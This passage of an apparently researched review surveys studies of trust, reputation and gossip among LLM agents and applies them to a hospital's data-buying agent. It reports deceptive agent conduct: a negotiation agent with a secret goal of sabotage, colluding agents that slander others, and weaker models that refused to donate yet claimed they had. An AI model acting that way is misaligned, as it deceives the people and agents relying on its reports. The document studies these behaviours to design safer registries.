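Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in all six of Chen's scenarios, averaging about 1 coin per agent per game out of a possible 4. GPT-5.1 had the highest, between 2.6 and 3.8. Flash's checks were expensive, but they don't account for most of the gap. Only 44 per cent of its agents survived in the scenarios with failures, so even with free checks, its agents would have averaged no more than about 1.75 coins there. In those scenarios, 99 per cent of the deaths happened because no agent had volunteered a password.

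Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That seems right wherever delay is harmful, but the scores result from the rules of this game, in which an agent dies in every round without a volunteer. A hospital that can postpone a battery order for a week does not face that penalty.

It is also unclear from the scores whether forming trust helps a model score higher. GPT-5.4 mini formed little trust by Chen's measure, yet with a reliable teammate it scored 3.4, about the same as Opus and more than Sonnet. It checked little to begin with, which saved it coins. In the scenarios with failures, it checked slightly more than the Claude models (2.9 times per game, against about 2.7) and scored lower than both every time.

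Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable teammate and ten times with each pattern of failures. Chen limits the findings to these six releases. The method is easier to reuse than the results, so before the hospital let its research agent buy data, it could test the agent with a scripted supplier that has a known record and count how many answers the agent checked.

### What models say about trust and what they do

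It would be simpler to ask an agent how much it trusts a partner than to infer it from the agent's actions. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared the two measures in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They used three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and paired each only with another copy of itself.

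They first tried to build trust in 24 ways. In some, the two copies exchanged three rounds of small talk. In others, the researchers supplied a ready-made friendly conversation, or a system prompt that described the other agent as, for example, a long-time collaborator. They then measured trust in three ways:

- A questionnaire of 18 items from psychology, such as whether the partner is dependable.
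- Investment games, in which the model chose how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to entrust to its partner.
- Persuasion tests, which recorded whether the model changed its answer to a disputed question after its partner argued against it. The argument was identical however the researchers had built trust.

The friendly treatments made all three models easier to persuade. After small talk alone, the models changed their answers to disputed yes-or-no questions 16 to 18 percentage points more often on average, and their stated faith in the partner rose by 7 to 15 points. But in half of the small-talk variants, they entrusted less of the $100,000 than they had without small talk.

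Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 treatments by their effect on each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. No two measures gave similar rankings. Correlations were between −0.04 and −0.54 for questionnaire scores and investments, between −0.34 and 0.13 for questionnaire scores and persuasion, and between −0.04 and −0.26 for the two behavioural measures, investments and persuasion.

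Most of these correlations are weak and are based on only 24 treatments. The treatment that most improved what a model said was usually not the one that most changed what it did. Because the correlations compare treatments rather than agents, they don't show that an agent that reports high trust will act distrustfully.

Even so, this is a problem for registries that ask agents for ratings. Suppose the research agent gives D 9 out of 10 after a friendly exchange but still checks six of every ten of D's answers. Its checks are better evidence of its trust than its rating. A registry could therefore ask for a log of how many answers the agent checked, how many of those were wrong and whether it bought from D again.

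The number of checks still measures only how much the agent relied on D, and the persuasion results suggest that a partner can win reliance just by being friendly. The wrong answers found are the best evidence of whether D deserved that reliance. To keep D's friendliness from affecting the rating, the hospital could have one copy of its model deal with D and a separate copy, which never sees the conversation, write the rating from the question, the answer and the later record.

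### Finding the saboteur and losing the deal

An agent can also judge a partner correctly but fail to act on that judgement. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* tested this with five agents that negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail while sounding like an ordinary bargainer. The other four aimed to reach a deal but had different priorities, and one or two of them bargained hard. Every project had at least one deal that all four could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

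After each project, the agents updated their trust in one another using a Beta score, a fixed rubric or their own criteria. The researchers focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models they tried either reached deals almost every time or often accepted deals worse than no deal. By the fifth project, agents in groups with two hard bargainers gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments.

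This didn't help them much. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal when agents had no trust scores, when they had Beta scores without instructions, and when they had Beta scores and a prompt with instructions for using them in proposals and votes.

| Model and group | No scores | Beta scores only | Beta scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 |
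| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 |

Scores without instructions never raised the deal rate significantly, whichever method produced them. Instructions helped Grok, particularly in the group with one hard bargainer, because it used the scores better. When the researchers gave agents with instructions the Beta scores that Grok had formed without instructions, the deal rate in that group rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent. Instructions were less effective without real scores, and Grok reached deals in 49 per cent of the same group's negotiations when it had instructions but every score was fixed at 0.5.

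Many of the failures were near misses, in which an honest agent proposed a deal that all the honest agents could accept, but one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur and could have expected it to vote no, which made the hard bargainer's own vote decisive. It recognised this in only 0.8 per cent of cases. With trust scores, near misses accounted for around 90 per cent of Gemini's failures in groups with two hard bargainers, and up to 48 per cent of Grok's.

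This is a reason not to let the model make the final routing decision. The research agent's model could count D's good and bad answers, and ordinary code could then compare the result with the hospital's threshold and block the purchase if it falls short. The threshold would have to suit the range of scores. With two hard bargainers, the Beta method gave honest agents averages of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51. These scores rank the agents well, but a threshold of 0.8 would exclude nearly everyone, and the saboteur scores about the same as an unknown agent.

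### Gossip among language models

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents play a donation game and can publish their opinions of each other, whereas the negotiating agents kept their scores private. In each round, one agent in a pair decides whether to pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. In the next round, that agent becomes the recipient, with a new partner. The same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. After each decision, the recipient can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones.

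Public messages can make giving worthwhile. If agents give only to those with a clean record, a donor gives up c now to keep its record clean and receives b in the next round. If it values the next round at a fraction γ of this one, giving is worthwhile when γb is at least c. It is still an equilibrium for every agent to refuse, because a clean record brings no benefit if nobody acts on it.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models and instructed the agents to pursue their own interests. Without gossip, agents on six of the models never gave anything. With gossip, the share of decisions in which agents gave ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. The lower averages are uncertain, with standard errors above 20 percentage points for two models. The game also went on indefinitely in theory, but each agent made only four decisions.

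The models that reason before answering followed their incentives more closely. They refused to give when the game had a known end or future rewards counted for little, because giving didn't benefit them in those cases. Some of the chat models gave anyway. Rival developers can easily exploit an agent that gives regardless of its incentives, but an agent that follows them will stop cooperating once a good reputation no longer benefits it.

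The researchers then added two colluding agents that gave nothing, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped giving to the pair. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on which number meant good. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with full messages, which supports attaching reasons to ratings, as Cairn does.

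In another test, donors could report on their own conduct, so they could lie to protect their reputations. The strong reasoning models mostly donated and reported their conduct honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to donate but claimed they had, which lowered their own earnings in the long run.

The study didn't test whether an agent would choose to slander a competitor. In the main experiment, a recipient has no particular reason to misreport a donor that it will never meet again and doesn't compete with. The researchers made the colluders lie. No agent in the study could win customers by slandering a competitor, as C's agent could by slandering D.

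*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar system called RepuNet. Its agents describe each other's reputation in words and with a number from −1 to 1, update it after meetings and gossip, and decide whom to stay connected to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, cooperation lasted with RepuNet but broke down without it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off exploitative ones.

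Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet seeds its population with altruistic agents. If so, its results show that reputation can protect existing cooperators, but not that self-interested agents will start to cooperate. Gossip in RepuNet can also lead an agent to drop a partner, but not to connect to an agent it has never met, however warmly others praise that agent. That rule would stop F's fake reviewers from directly winning F customers, but slander would still have its full effect.

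*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) tests programs simpler than language models. They learn by trial and error and average their opinions with those of nearby agents. With reputation, they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, compared with almost none without it. But this cooperation is almost built into the experiment, because an agent's own reputation, from −1 to 1, counts directly towards its reward. An agent that defects among cooperators gains 1 extra point a round, but loses 2 if its reputation goes from best to worst.

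Wu and Silva's second game is more useful because it shows how far gossip should spread. The agents picked apples that stopped growing back if everyone picked too many. Average harvests were about 50 without reputation and above 110 with it. Sharing opinions with the whole population gave the largest harvests but divided them less equally than sharing with neighbours did. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad name everywhere has trouble repairing its reputation. All gossip in the model is truthful, but a false accusation would presumably be just as hard to escape.

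### Reluctance to give bad marks

In the language-model studies, agents often favoured positive or neutral reports about one another over negative ones, which bears directly on ratings. Ren and colleagues report that their agents preferred to pass on positive gossip, and say that people do the opposite. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the chat models mostly responded to a refusal with neutral comments, while the reasoning models usually criticised it. In the negotiations, agents recorded far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about honest partners. When agents chose their own criteria, they gave obstruction at most 3.3 per cent of the weight, even though the saboteur's only aim was to obstruct.

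A language-model rater may therefore leave out complaints even when retaliation is not a risk. As with inflated marketplace ratings, the research agent should give complaints more weight than praise. It could also ask more specific questions, such as "Which of D's answers did later records contradict?", which leaves less room for politeness than "How was D?"

### Do models favour their own kind?

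Agents from rival developers will often run on different models, and an agent might give higher ratings to others that run on the same model as it does. Most experiments so far can't detect this because every language-model agent in a group ran on the same model. Buyl and colleagues, who also paired agents running on the same model, leave open whether language models treat each other as an in-group.

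In one treatment, Buyl and colleagues told the model only that it was talking to another AI. This made the model easier to persuade by only about 1 percentage point, and they conclude that knowing the partner is an AI doesn't create trust by itself. Their investment results don't fit that conclusion well. The same treatment raised the share of money that models entrusted to their partner by about 12 points in both the $10 and the $1,000 games, roughly as much as prompts describing a close relationship. There was no matching treatment with a human partner, so these results can't show that models prefer AI agents to people.

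*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* provides a better test of whether agents are lenient towards their own model, because in some runs the saboteur used a different model from the agents trying to identify it. In groups with one hard bargainer, Grok agents identified a Gemini saboteur 5.4 points more often than a Grok one, which could mean that they were lenient towards their own model. Gemini agents showed the opposite pattern, identifying a Grok saboteur 6.5 points less often than a Gemini one.

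Together, the two results suggest that Grok saboteurs were harder to spot than Gemini ones. Let s be how much easier a Gemini saboteur is to spot, and f how much favouritism helps a saboteur that shares the rater's model. Then s + f = 5.4 for the Grok agents and f − s = −6.5 for the Gemini agents, so s is about 6 points and f about −0.6, which means favouritism had practically no effect here. The results cover only two models and one kind of judgement, identifying the least trustworthy of four partners. A rater might still give its own model's answers slightly higher marks without changing which partner it ranks last.

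A registry could run the same comparison on its own ratings if each one recorded which models the rater and the rated agent used. Raters on each model would have to judge agents on both models, because otherwise favouritism can't be distinguished from a real difference in quality. A2A doesn't reveal an agent's model, so developers would have to disclose it.

### Trust links between deployed agents

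Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, studied agents on a live network, whereas all of these experiments put agents in games that researchers designed. The network runs on the Pilot Protocol, which gives AI agents addresses and encrypted connections and lets two agents communicate only after both agree to a trust link. Calin, who also created the protocol, took a snapshot of 626 agents on 11 February 2026. Encryption hid their messages, so the data contain only links, addresses and the agents' claimed skills.

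The agents had 1,567 links with one another, or about five each. The best-connected agent reported 39 links, while 66 agents had no links to others, though most of those 66 had a link to themselves. About two-thirds of the agents belonged to one connected network. Two agents with a partner in common were linked to each other 38 per cent of the time, and average clustering was 47 times what random linking would produce.

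Calin compares this with human society and writes that no human designed the structure. According to the paper, most of the agents found the protocol, installed it and chose their partners without human help. Calin acknowledges that people deployed some of the agents by hand and that the data don't distinguish these from the rest, so the snapshot can't confirm that claim.

A trust link on Pilot is also much weaker than trust in another agent's work, because it only gives permission to connect. The data don't show whether an agent relied on its partner's answers, checked them or ever sent it a message. Calin takes the 149,170 requests to the network's registry, about 238 per agent, as a sign of active use. Idle agents would send that many in about two hours, because each agent automatically signals every 30 seconds that it is still online.

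Some of the patterns may come from automated set-up rather than social behaviour. About 64 per cent of the agents had a trust link to themselves, which serves no purpose in communication. Calin suggests that set-up scripts may have linked each agent to a list that included its own address. Many links also joined agents with neighbouring addresses, which the registry assigns in order of arrival. A script that registered agents in batches and linked everyone in a batch would produce these links, the self-links and the tight clusters without any agent having judged another. Calin instead compares the links between neighbouring addresses to people befriending those who live nearby.
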